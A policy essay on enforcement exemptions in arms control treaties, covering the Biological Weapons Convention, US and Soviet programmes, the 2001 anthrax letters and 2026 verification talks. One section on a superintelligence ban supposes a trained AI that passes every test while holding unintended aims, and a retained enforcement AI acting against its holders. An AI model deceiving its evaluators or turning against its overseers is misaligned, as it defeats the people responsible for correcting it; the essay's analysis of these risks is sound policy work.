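# Enforcement exemptions in arms control and the risks they create

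## What an enforcement exemption is and why treaties contain them

Arms control treaties ban or limit weapons, along with the materials, facilities and tests used to make them. Many also let someone keep part of what they ban. For example, Article 3 of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention lets states that have given up anti-personnel mines keep no more than "the minimum number absolutely necessary" to develop and teach ways of finding and clearing them. An enforcement exemption is a treaty provision, or a gap that negotiators leave on purpose, that lets someone keep a restricted capability for defence, verification or enforcement. The weapons, materials, skills or systems they keep are the retained capability.

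Exemptions exist because detecting and responding to a treaty violation can require materials or capabilities much like those the treaty forbids. A laboratory that tests soil samples for nerve agent needs a little of the agent to check its instruments. Researchers who want a vaccine against a germ weapon usually have to handle the germ. A state whose rival has secretly rebuilt its missiles can match them quickly only if it still has the knowledge and facilities to build missiles.

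The strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a would-be violator unless the consequences look worse than the gains. In 1961 he wrote an article in *Foreign Affairs* on what should happen after detection. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) returned to the argument. Iklé doubted that world opinion would do much, since public memory is short, and he thought political and economic sanctions were unlikely to work without military ones behind them. Military measures could either restore the balance as it stood before the treaty or go further and punish the violator. Restoration alone is a weak threat, which Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because a violator who escapes detection wins and one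 who is caught is roughly back where he started.

Either response requires capability, and a treaty's members will have it ready only if they kept some of it or the means to rebuild it. This is the simplest form of the argument for an exemption.

How much of a banned weapon states need to keep depends on what they keep it for. To defend itself against violators, a state needs enough to test masks, detectors, drugs and vaccines, which is far less than it would need for an attack. Verification requires small numbers of reference samples and of people who know from the inside what a weapons programme looks like. Coercing violators requires much more. A force that has to stop a violator must be able to beat whatever the violator has built, so the retained capability has no obvious upper limit and may have to grow with the threat. Proposals for an international force with its own nuclear weapons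 are the extreme case.

### Five rules for drawing the line

Negotiators have used five main ways to separate what a state may keep from what it must give up, and they often combine two or more in a single article.

One rule, which lawyers call a general purpose criterion, bans items by their intended purpose rather than by name. Under the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention published by the OPCW, the treaty's implementing body, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose such as medicine, protection against chemical weapons or law enforcement. The Biological Weapons Convention works in a similar way, and the ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* describes its ban on biological agents as not absolute for this reason. The rule covers substances nobody has invented yet, but no instrument can measure intent. Both conventions therefore also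 require the types and quantities to fit the stated purpose. A few grams of nerve agent may be for testing gas masks, for example, but several tonnes are not. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, describes this requirement as an objective element that guards against abuse of the intent test.

A rule based on physical effect bans an event but not the work around it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, for example, bans every nuclear explosion but does not stop states from maintaining their warheads by other means. *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, lists the treaty as still not in force. Outsiders have a fair chance of detecting an explosion with seismometers and other sensors, but they learn much less about anything that stops short of one.

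Inspectors can verify limits on quantity and place by counting and visiting. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, provides for a single small-scale facility where a state may make the chemicals on the treaty's most tightly controlled list for permitted purposes. Inspectors can compare the amount at a declared facility with the amount the state reported, but this does little to help with undeclared facilities.

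Exclusion from inspection is more unusual because it removes material from inspectors' view. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for its inspection agreements, allows a state without nuclear weapons to withdraw nuclear material from inspection while using it for a permitted military activity, such as fuelling a submarine. Carlson (2021) explains that this option is inferred from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans such states from having nuclear explosives and requires inspection of material in peaceful use, but neither bans non-explosive military uses nor requires inspection of them. The state tells the agency the quantity and composition of the withdrawn material, but the agency has no right to approve the military activity or see classified details of it.

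The last rule depends only on who the holder is. In the text on UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* page, a nuclear-weapon state is one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which only five countries had done. The date is not open to dispute, but the treaty contains no enforcement reason for the distinction, and Article VI commits all parties, including the five, to negotiate towards disarmament. The rule therefore fits the definition of an enforcement exemption only loosely. An enforcement role has nonetheless developed around the distinction. The same five states hold the permanent seats on the UN Security Council, and Roberts saw the major powers' capacity to enforce arms control treaties becoming a condition of their special status in the UN.

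### Five ways of failing

Even the mine exemption, one of the most modest of these provisions, has drawn complaints. Landmine Monitor's *Mines Retained* puts the declared total at 143,160 mines, with 31 states holding more than 1,000 each. Human Rights Watch (2024) objected that many of these states use up none of their mines from one year to the next, which makes the mines look like ordinary stockpiles, and therefore like violations. It also found many gaps in the reports that states must file, and argued that technical advances have made live mines unnecessary for training. The declarations lend that last argument some support, since 99 states keep no mines, including 37 that once had stockpiles. This evidence is not conclusive, because a state with no mined land and no clearance teams has little to train for.

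The complaint about unused mines is partly that outsiders cannot tell permitted from banned activity, and this problem is much larger when the permitted activity is research. Iklé was writing mainly about a nuclear test ban, where a state either tests or does not. Roberts notes that later treaties gave up that clarity by allowing defensive chemical and biological work while banning offensive work, and he calls the dividing line in biology "murky". Equipment is little help in telling the two apart. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) observes that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, whereas a missile silo is hard to mistake for anything else. States have tried to reduce the uncertainty with confidence-building measures, which are declarations or visits intended to show that an activity is permitted. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), members of the biological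 convention exchange information on their defence programmes in this way, but the convention has no formal verification regime to check it. A programme that complies with the treaty can therefore still do harm, because a rival that cannot rule out weapons work may start a programme of its own.

Retaining a stock also creates the risk of theft, accidental release, and misuse by a disgruntled employee with access to it. Human Rights Watch cites theft and capture as risks even for training mines. A pathogen could do far more harm in far smaller amounts, and the people best placed to misuse it are those whom the exemption allows to handle it.

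Breakout is a move from permitted activity to the banned capability, fast enough that others cannot respond in time. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2009) recalled asking in 1976 whether India, which had exploded one device, "had" the bomb. He thought the useful answer was a schedule of how many weapons a government could produce and how soon. He compared this to Switzerland, which does not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. The United States needed about five years to build its first two nuclear weapons, while India, having already made some, might need a few weeks or less. Schelling concluded that in a world officially free of nuclear weapons, perhaps a dozen countries would hold "hair-trigger mobilization plans" to rebuild them, and every crisis would tempt somebody to strike first.

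Schelling reasoned from scenarios and said he had not seen the analysis needed to test them. His argument also limits how much exemptions can be blamed for rearmament, since scientists and laboratories outlast the weapons even where a treaty exempts nothing. An exemption makes rearming faster by keeping the staff in practice and the equipment running, and governments sometimes want one for that reason. During the test ban negotiations, a proposal to outlaw preparations for a test failed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article I* records one US objection, that such a rule might have interfered with the country's ability to resume testing if it ever left the treaty.

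Permitted work may expand without anyone taking an obviously illegal step. A programme set up to defend against known threats can move on to possible ones, which gives its staff a reason to create the threats they are meant to guard against. Budgets and careers also come to depend on the work. Members of the mine convention saw some risk of such expansion and agreed at a review conference that each state keeping mines would review its number every year and destroy the excess. This is easier to arrange for stored mines than for research.

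Finally, the holder may abuse its position. It can use the retained capability against states that have violated nothing, or to escape the rules it enforces. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a mild version of the second danger. Any amendment needs the votes of all the nuclear-weapon states that are parties, so any one of them can block a change to the terms on which it keeps its weapons. Schelling notes that non-nuclear governments have often objected to the treaty as discriminatory. Control over evidence also matters. Roberts reported that many friends and allies of the United States thought Washington chronically unreliable in finding and sharing evidence of violations, though he suspected that some of them found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to act on it.

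### The same problem with artificial superintelligence

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who want to ban its development generally worry about two risks. Alignment risk is the risk that an AI pursues aims its makers and overseers did not intend. Developers train such a system rather than writing its aims line by line. They run very large amounts of data through it and adjust its internal numbers until its output improves, and the result may behave well in every test while having learned something other than what they wanted. Misuse risk is the risk that people use a capability for harmful or illegitimate ends, and it remains even if the AI does exactly what its operators tell it.

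No agreed measurement marks the point at which an AI becomes superintelligent, so proposals for a ban tend to regulate the inputs used to build one. One input is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. MIRI's *Summary* describes a draft treaty that would forbid any training above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of what the 2023 model GPT-4 took. The draft is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The other main input is AI chips, processors specialised for this kind of arithmetic, which developers link together by the thousand in data centres. Chips are convenient to control because so few companies can make them. NVIDIA designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them on machines that only ASML builds.

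The same difficulties arise here. Someone would have to find hidden chips, judge what the declared ones are doing, and stop a violator in time. Daley points out that a single cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so an inspector would face much the same problem as one looking at a fermenter. Breakout could also be harder to reverse than with most weapons, since a trained model is a file that its owner can copy. Daley writes that a regime that discovers a forbidden training run only after the copying "provides information, not a warning".

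AI would also be a tool of enforcement. Daley describes it as the object of an agreement, an instrument for monitoring that agreement and a source of better evasion. If violators could use advanced AI to hide or defend their work, the enforcers might want something at least as capable. A retained enforcement AI is one that exceeds the limits set for everyone else and is kept to detect, stop or defend against violations. It would be a retained capability, like a vial of anthrax in a defence laboratory or a warhead in a national arsenal. A warhead can fall into the wrong hands or go off by accident, but it has no aims of its own, whereas a sufficiently capable AI might also act against the people who hold it, when the ban had left no comparable system to oppose it.

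It is an open question whether an agreement to stop dangerous AI development would need such an AI system. The answer depends largely on how much of the enforcement chip controls, inspectors and ordinary software could handle. If the agreement did need one, that AI could become the largest alignment and misuse risk remaining under the ban.

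## Defensive research under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It bans a whole class of weapons, but it contains no list of forbidden germs and created no body of inspectors. Its members may keep and research any germ or toxin they can justify for protection. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can therefore hold the same samples, and under the treaty they differ mainly in what the samples are for. Disputes over the purpose of such work began in 1975 and were still going on in late 2026.

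### The two clauses of Article I

Article I bars states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for medical, protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bans weapons and equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". Only the first ban makes an exception for protective work.

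The agents clause is an example of the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, explains that the rule suits biology because it covers new discoveries without a list to update and leaves room for peaceful work. The bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, for example, occur in nature, and doctors and vets need samples to diagnose the diseases. Guthrie adds that diplomats rarely mention the criterion directly, although analysts regard it as key to judging compliance.

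Raxter (2021), in *A Dangerous Loophole*, objects that "no justification" sets the bar too low. In its ordinary meaning, the phrase would let a state keep almost anything for which it could offer even a minor justification. The requirement about types and quantities should prevent this, but it is weaker in biology than in chemistry because germs multiply. A laboratory with a small, well-justified sample can later grow a large stock from it.

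The treaty's clause on delivery devices looks stricter than its clause on agents. In *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, Enemark reads it as a ban that applies whatever the holder's motive, because the treaty uses the word "designed" and not "intended". In Enemark's example, a rifle used to stir a can of paint is still designed to fire bullets. On this reading, even a museum run by a member state could not keep a biological bomb. James Leonard, who led the original US negotiations, said the wording was stricter because an exemption for defensive delivery devices would have let every country build the components of an entire weapon in the name of defence.

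However, the clause refers to design "for hostile purposes", so a government lawyer can argue that engineers who build a replica for a wind tunnel have designed it for testing. The words "such agents" also refer to the agents that the treaty forbids, which do not include harmless substitutes. But Leonard's account of the drafting counts against this argument, and a faithful copy of a weapon has the features that made the original a weapon.

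Neither clause mentions research. A British draft of 1969 would have banned research aimed at producing biological weapons, but the final text left this ban out. The omission gives defensive programmes much of their legal latitude, since a state can investigate how an attack would work and still claim that it is not "developing" anything.

### The toxins the CIA kept

The US rules on defensive research are older than the convention. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and restricted American work on them to defence. A memorandum issued the same day by Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, allowed research into the offensive aspects of germs when necessary "to determine what defensive measures are required". Enemark notes that the United States later interpreted its duties under the convention in the same way. In February 1970 Nixon extended the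 renunciation to toxins, which are poisons made by living things and fell between biological and chemical weapons.

Since the 1950s, the CIA had worked with an Army unit at Fort Detrick, Maryland, on poisons for covert operations. Richard Helms, the agency's director in 1970, later testified that he had told his staff to destroy their stock. He gave the order orally. The official in charge of the stock instead kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, and a few milligrams of cobra venom in an agency storeroom in Washington. CIA staff found them in 1975, and a Senate committee under Frank Church made the discovery the subject of its first public hearings that September. The official told the senators that he had thought the president's order applied to the Defense Department, and that the toxin had been difficult and expensive to make.

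One custodian kept the toxin because he valued it and found a reading of the rules that let him. No government had decided to cheat, but nobody checked for five years. An outside inspector would have had little chance of finding a few small containers in an office building. After the hearings, scientists who used shellfish toxin to study how nerves work asked the government not to destroy the stock. It went to medical research, and this use gave the same poison a justification under the agents clause.

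### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, which took formal custody of the treaty text along with the United States and Britain, violated the convention from the start. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made vaccines and medicines for civilian use. It ran much of a greatly enlarged weapons programme through Biopreparat and the rest through military laboratories. Estimates put the total staff in the tens of thousands.

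Western governments had suspicions but little proof. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site. Western governments got good evidence only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites. The visits had stopped by the mid-1990s and gave foreigners no access to Russia's main military laboratories. The US State Department has since said it believes Russia still has an offensive programme.

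The exemption for peaceful and protective work helped to hide the violation, because a vaccine institute had a lawful reason to own dangerous germs, high-containment rooms and large fermenters. But the exemption probably did not cause the violation, since a government prepared to deceive on this scale could also have hidden laboratories under a stricter treaty that lacked inspectors. Removing the exemption would have made a discovered laboratory harder to explain, but it would also have stopped legitimate vaccine work everywhere else.

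### Three American projects

In September 2001 three reporters, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad, disclosed in the *New York Times* that the United States had been running classified projects to assess biological threats. Such work, sometimes called red teaming, involves studying how an enemy might attack in order to prepare against it. Enemark compares three of the projects with the wording of Article I, and warns that the reporters appear to be the only public source for what was done. The government maintained that all of the work was defensive and therefore lawful.

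Project Clear Vision, which the CIA ran from 1997 to 2000, comes closest to a violation. The contractor Battelle built small bombs to a Soviet design for spreading bacteria and tested them with harmless substitutes. Since no dangerous agent was involved, the objection falls under the convention's clause on means of delivery. Before the tests, some government lawyers thought the work complied so long as nobody intended to use the bombs offensively. Other officials replied that a weapon is meant to inflict harm, whoever holds it.

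Enemark suggests that American law may have encouraged the more permissive view. The US criminal statute on biological weapons exempts delivery systems held for protective or peaceful purposes, but the treaty does not. The exemption may explain why officials believed they were acting lawfully, but a country cannot change its obligations to other states by passing a domestic law. Leonard's explanation of the delivery clause also applies directly to Clear Vision, because he said the negotiators had meant to rule out building a bomb in the name of defence.

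Project Bacchus, in 1999 and 2000, tested whether a terrorist could build a plant for making anthrax from commercially available equipment without any government noticing. The plant worked and produced about two pounds of harmless bacteria. On a favourable reading, under the agents clause, the project made a small amount of a harmless organism to learn what an enemy could do. Enemark also considers an unfavourable reading under the delivery clause, in which the United States had built equipment designed for hostile use and lacked only the dangerous germ, and concludes that the project's legality was "at best questionable". This seems a little harsh, because the delivery clause covers equipment designed to use biological agents, whereas the plant was designed to make them. The better objection is that the plant gave the United States a production capability that would have become illegal as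 soon as anthrax was put into it.

Project Jefferson involved a real pathogen, a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists reported in 1997 they had modified to overcome Russia's standard vaccine in hamsters. The Defense Intelligence Agency wanted a copy of the strain. Enemark describes the project in some places as completed and in others as planned. In September 2001, the Pentagon said publicly that the work was still awaiting legal review. Only the convention's clause on agents applies to the project. Officials argued that its purpose was to develop countermeasures to a known threat and that the quantity would be limited to one gram or less. Critics could reply that a strain made to defeat a vaccine is a type of agent with no peaceful use in any quantity. Enemark thinks the official reading is probably fairer, but still sees room to doubt the peaceful purpose of any project with military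 links that copies a way of making anthrax resist the most likely countermeasure.

The US government's view of what counts as defence broadened over time. A 1975 memorandum approved "vulnerability studies" but did not expressly authorise new pathogens or new ways of turning them into weapons. In 1989 David Huxsoll, the commander of the Army's medical research institute for infectious diseases, told the Senate that the convention prohibited research to make microorganisms more virulent, more stable or easier to spread. By 2004 the federal government was planning a biodefence centre to study several of those subjects. The centre's deputy director listed its tasks in a presentation, and Enemark points out that the list would describe an offensive programme equally well. Federal spending on biodefence also rose, from $414 million in the 2001 financial year to $7.6 billion in 2005, largely in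 response to the anthrax letters of 2001.

### Checking intent without inspectors

None of these cases went before an international body with the power to investigate. A state that suspects another may ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Members began studying verification in the early 1990s, then spent years negotiating a legally binding protocol that would have included declarations and visits to laboratories. The talks collapsed in July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk. Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson became public less than two months later. Some critics suspected that the government wanted to keep such projects out of declarations, but the timing alone does not prove this.

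Inspectors could have established that Battelle had built bombs, because a bomb is a physical object and the delivery clause does not depend heavily on motive. It would have been much harder for them to decide whether a gram of vaccine-resistant anthrax was for protection. They would have needed to examine budgets, plans and correspondence, which a defence ministry may have good reason to withhold because they could reveal the attacks it cannot yet stop.

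The convention relies instead on confidence-building measures, which its members introduced in 1986 and expanded in 1991. Members are supposed to submit annual declarations covering their high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants, unusual disease outbreaks and past weapons programmes. For most of the system's history, fewer than half of them took part. Other states can compare a declaration with publications, satellite images and earlier declarations. A declaration also commits a government to an account that a defector or a leaked document may later contradict.

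However, nobody checks the returns, and a false one looks much like a true one. The Soviet Union took part when the exchange began in 1987, while its weapons programme was still running. In 2001, arms control specialists pointed out that the three American projects were missing from US declarations. If the projects were as defensive as the government said, declaring them in outline would have done little harm and made its claim more believable.

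### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

*The INTENT Framework*, by Bijl, Cürük and Ding, reports that Cuba publicly accused the United States under the convention in 1996 of dropping a crop pest from an aircraft, and that Denmark and the Netherlands responded that the convention did not cover insects. The members therefore disagreed about what counted as a biological weapon as well as about the facts.

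The most serious test came after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when Russia alleged that the United States had been funding military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The Pentagon confirmed that year that it had spent about $200 million since 2005 on 46 Ukrainian laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites, under a programme that began as an effort to secure dangerous materials left over from the Soviet Union. Russia argued that the programme's stated public health purpose was false.

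Russia first used Article V, but the consultative meeting in Geneva ended that September without agreement. Russia then became the first state to bring a complaint under Article VI, and proposed that the Security Council set up a commission to investigate. Only Russia and China voted for the proposal on 2 November 2022. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The UN's disarmament chief had told the Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Bijl and colleagues recount that other governments accused Russia of using the convention to spread disinformation and draw attention away from the war.

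The public evidence supports those governments. Defence ministry funding and freezers of dangerous germs are normal in disease surveillance, and the agents clause permits them. Still, the vote did not clear the laboratories as an inspection could have. The only body able to order an investigation was political, and both the accuser and the accused had a veto there, so Russia was free to repeat the charge.

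In June 2026 the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released material that her office presented as evidence of longstanding American funding for more than 120 laboratories abroad, according to RFE/RL's *US Releases Taxpayer-Funded Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*. Russia's Defence Ministry said the release supported its allegations about Ukrainian biolabs. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that the ministry drew particular attention to a map of Ukrainian laboratories where studies involved the pathogens behind plague, anthrax and Ebola. Raymond (2026) took the opposite view in *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*, a fact-check for the Irish site The Journal. The funding was no secret, and a list of pathogens does not show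 what anyone meant to do with them. In October the Russian diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov went further, saying that the United States had explicitly labelled a laboratory in Odesa a store of biological weapons, according to *Русија* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Србија.

### The verification talks in 2026

Members agreed in 2022 to return to verification, and gave a working group four years to recommend ways of strengthening the convention. The effort gained some unexpected political support in September 2025, when President Donald Trump pledged to build an AI verification system. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, saw the pledge as a chance for those who want a stronger treaty.

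By the end of the August 2026 session, delegations had provisionally accepted 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They are further from agreement than this figure suggests, because the group works by consensus. One state can block the whole text, and delegations would then not be bound by the parts already accepted. The Chair had noted in February that the remaining text might be the most difficult. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, while the United States has opposed several passages that most other delegations accept.

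The draft would not create any inspectors to verify compliance. Delegations agree that the 2027 review conference should set up another working group to discuss verification, but they have argued over whether the group's terms should mention "legally-binding" measures. Some states regard these as the only effective kind, while others would combine binding and voluntary measures. In February, the United States proposed limiting verification to Article I and to Article II, which requires states to destroy or convert their existing stocks. Many delegations resisted, some because they also want verification to cover the promise of peaceful scientific cooperation in Article X.

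Talks on confidence-building measures went better. Russia pressed the group to consider existing proposals, including its own for declarations of military laboratories overseas. These declarations would cover the kind of activity Russia complained about in Ukraine. On the last day of the August session, the delegations accepted a compromise that balanced changes to the declarations against voluntary measures. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that controls on exports of biological materials and technology remained deeply contested. The group's final session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that "the whole process risks imploding" if there is no agreement.

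### Scoring laboratories instead of proving intent

The INTENT framework, which NTI published, is an attempt to get round the problem of motive. Bijl and colleagues, who work at a Dutch safety authority and a Berlin university hospital, accept that hostile intent is practically impossible to prove. They would have auditors score each laboratory or production plant on four indicators:

- technical risk, such as holding dangerous agents without a good reason or without proper containment
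- executive oversight, including safety committees and training
- negligence, such as missing safety plans or a failure to vet staff
- transparency, including willingness to accept audits and peer review

Each indicator receives a score from Tier 1, for good practice, to Tier 4, for strong signs of misuse or dangerous carelessness. The average gives the facility's overall tier, and a Tier 4 result could justify a formal investigation. Bijl and colleagues hope governments will find a graded score easier to accept than a verdict of guilty or innocent. They acknowledge that states may fear espionage and disagree about what "sufficient oversight" means, that poorer countries may struggle to meet the standards, and that the convention has no trained auditors.

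The framework would be useful for finding badly run laboratories, but it is less convincing as a test for weapons work. One difficulty is that it averages the indicators. A facility in Tier 1 on three indicators and Tier 4 on technical risk would average 1.75, close to Tier 2, the level for work that is probably peaceful but has uneven safety practices. A competent weapons programme might look like this, since its managers would also want trained staff, vetted employees and good containment. An underfunded public health laboratory with an honest purpose could easily score worse.

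Clear Vision was the project most likely to have broken the treaty, because it involved a delivery device, and none of the four indicators covers those. Its main weakness in the scoring would have been secrecy, since it used harmless bacteria and government lawyers had discussed it in advance. The framework also depends on access to the facilities it scores, so it would not have covered a laboratory that a state had not revealed. Refusing to admit auditors to a known site, however, would count against that site under transparency.

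### Whether defensive work provokes offensive work

Critics of threat assessment also make a more serious claim, that defensive research can lead other states to build weapons. Enemark concludes that some American biodefence policies make biological attacks more likely by weakening the norm against deliberately causing disease. This is plausible, because a rival that sees secret work on bombs or modified germs may assume the worst and begin similar work, also in the name of defence. But Enemark does not identify a government that began an offensive programme because of Clear Vision or the other projects.

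Offensive or ambiguous work in one country has led to defensive work in another, and this influence is the easiest to document. Clear Vision copied a Soviet bomb, and Jefferson was a response to Russian research.

There is also evidence that governments read each other's defensive research as a threat. In 2005 the US State Department concluded that China kept some elements of an offensive capability, and pointed to published Chinese military studies of airborne bacteria and viruses. American biodefence planners were pursuing similar subjects, which Enemark calls a double standard. The episode shows how research can feed suspicion, but it does not show that either country built a weapon as a result.

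Suspicion has helped to start offensive programmes. During the Second World War, Britain and the United States worked on germ weapons partly because they feared a German programme, which turned out to be very small. But they feared German weapons, not German defensive research, and no treaty banned either side from developing such weapons.

The Soviet case is the most important and the hardest to interpret. Moscow enlarged its programme after the United States had given up its own, which is difficult to explain as a simple reaction to American activity. One possible explanation is that Soviet leaders did not believe the renunciation. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued in 2000 that US intelligence had encouraged this disbelief by using double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. Whether those reports changed any Soviet decision can only be inferred.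 Even if they did, the Soviet Union was reacting to false reports of offensive work, not to real research on vaccines or detectors.

Many people in the Soviet programme believed that the United States had a hidden programme of its own. Ken Alibek, the deputy director of Biopreparat, wrote in a 1999 memoir that he had justified his own job this way for years. In December 1991 he joined a Soviet delegation that toured American sites, including Fort Detrick, and he came away convinced that the American offensive programme had ended. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report to the contrary, and he resigned soon afterwards.

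## Harm and danger from permitted stocks of anthrax and smallpox

Defensive work on germs can also do harm even if no foreign government reacts to it. Someone with access can steal from a permitted stock, and germs can escape from a laboratory by accident. The most serious case so far is the American anthrax attack of 2001, which the US government blames on one of its own biodefence scientists.

### The anthrax letters

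In September and October 2001, somebody posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to news organisations in New York and Florida and to two US senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. The notes carried the date of the 11 September attacks and imitated the language of Islamist terrorists. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), at least 22 people fell ill, half of them with the more dangerous inhaled form, and five died. The dead were a photo editor in Florida, two postal workers in Washington, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut, whose post had probably picked up spores from other letters. Another 31 people tested positive for exposure, and about 10,000 took antibiotics as a precaution. Spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms, and one large sorting centre in New Jersey stayed closed until March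 2005.

All five victims had the same strain of anthrax, known as Ames. The strain came from a dead cow in Texas in 1981 and went to the Army's biodefence institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, which later shared it with other laboratories. Nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of Ames, so the spores almost certainly descended from a research stock, whoever posted them.

The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a former scientist at the institute, before it cleared him, and the government paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. In 2007 investigators concluded that the spores came from a single flask at the institute, labelled RMR-1029. Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years, had created and maintained the batch. He died of an overdose in July 2008, as prosecutors prepared to charge him. In February 2010 the Department of Justice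 closed the case and announced that he had carried out the attacks alone.

Much of the evidence against Ivins was circumstantial. He had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing, which was unusual for him, and could not explain why. The letters were posted in Princeton, near the office of a sorority he had been obsessed with for decades. Prosecutors also argued that he feared for the future of the anthrax vaccine programme, which revived after the attacks. In their account, he got the anthrax and his expertise from a defensive programme, and his motive was to protect it.

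### What remains disputed

The case never went to trial. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), an independent study requested by the FBI, found that scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic results were consistent with Ivins's flask as the source but did not prove it, because some of the mutations found in both the letters and the flask might have arisen independently in another laboratory's cultures. The flask was not the immediate source, so if the anthrax did come from it, someone must have grown more. The committee saw no scientific basis for estimating how much time or skill that took, and it offered no view on anyone's guilt.

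The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit office, raised similar doubts in *Anthrax* (2014). It found that the FBI had not fully studied how the mutations arise, had not tightly controlled how laboratories took their samples, and had given no measure of the uncertainty in its results. The FBI replied that it had "complete confidence" in the science and that its conclusion had never rested on science alone, according to PBS Frontline's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* (2014).

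People who worked on the investigation disagree about Ivins's guilt. Claire Fraser-Liggett, a geneticist whose work helped link the flask to the letters, said she would have voted to acquit him, according to ProPublica's *New evidence disputes case against Bruce E. Ivins*. The FBI never proved that he made the powder, wrote the letters or drove to Princeton, and it found no spores in his home or cars. His former superior rejected the alleged motive because the Pentagon had already approved another year of funding for his vaccine research. But Paul Keim, whose laboratory tested more than 1,500 samples for the FBI, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Science in anthrax letter case comes under attack* that the 2011 review had affirmed the strength of the match. A retired FBI scientist who had voiced concern about pressure to solve the case quickly still thought the bureau had "got the right guy".

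The evidence that the anthrax came from a laboratory is much stronger than the evidence that Ivins sent it. The National Research Council mentioned inconsistent traces of Ames DNA at an overseas site linked to a terrorist group, and asked for a fuller review. But a terrorist group that had the Ames strain would probably also have got it from a research collection, directly or indirectly.

### Who could reach the anthrax

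Security at the institute was poor enough to leave room for other suspects. ProPublica's *Secret reports with security spotty many had access to anthrax* describes two official reviews from 2002, which found that new staff could work with deadly germs before their background checks were complete. The personnel database omitted 213 employees and still listed 80 people who had left. Staff at two of the three laboratories at Fort Detrick did not know about the Army's regulation on managing hazardous germs, and those at the third ignored it as outdated. ProPublica estimates that up to 419 people had access to the flask or to spores taken from it, while Wiser, Gordon and Engelberg (2011), in *Government Settles Anthrax Suit for $2.5 million*, put the number at up to 219.

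Better stock control would have helped only a little, because a thief needs just a trace of bacteria to grow more, and a worker can grow replacements for whatever is missing. Security therefore depends heavily on choosing the right staff. A court-authorised panel of psychiatrists and other experts concluded in 2011 that Ivins's psychiatric history should have barred him from the security clearance he needed to work with anthrax. CBS News' *Panel* reports that he had named a psychiatrist on his disclosure forms, but background investigators never interviewed her or looked at her records. The panel was working with hindsight and had accepted that he was the likely culprit, but the failure to follow up matters even if he was innocent, because a dangerous employee could have been cleared in the same way.

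In 2003 the institute began tracking its germs more closely, and it now requires regular medical and behavioural screening of staff who handle them. The Army still granted Ivins a security clearance in 2004, and CBS News reports that the Army did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009. The government paid the Florida victim's family $2.5 million in 2011 without admitting negligence.

### Live anthrax from Dugway

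In May 2015 a private laboratory found live anthrax in a sample that should have contained only dead spores. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah that supplied killed anthrax to laboratories developing defenses against biological attack. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) gives the final count as 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors between 2004 and 2015. The recipients were in all 50 states and nine foreign countries, according to the U.S. Army investigation. Early counts were lower, partly because some laboratories had passed their samples on to others.

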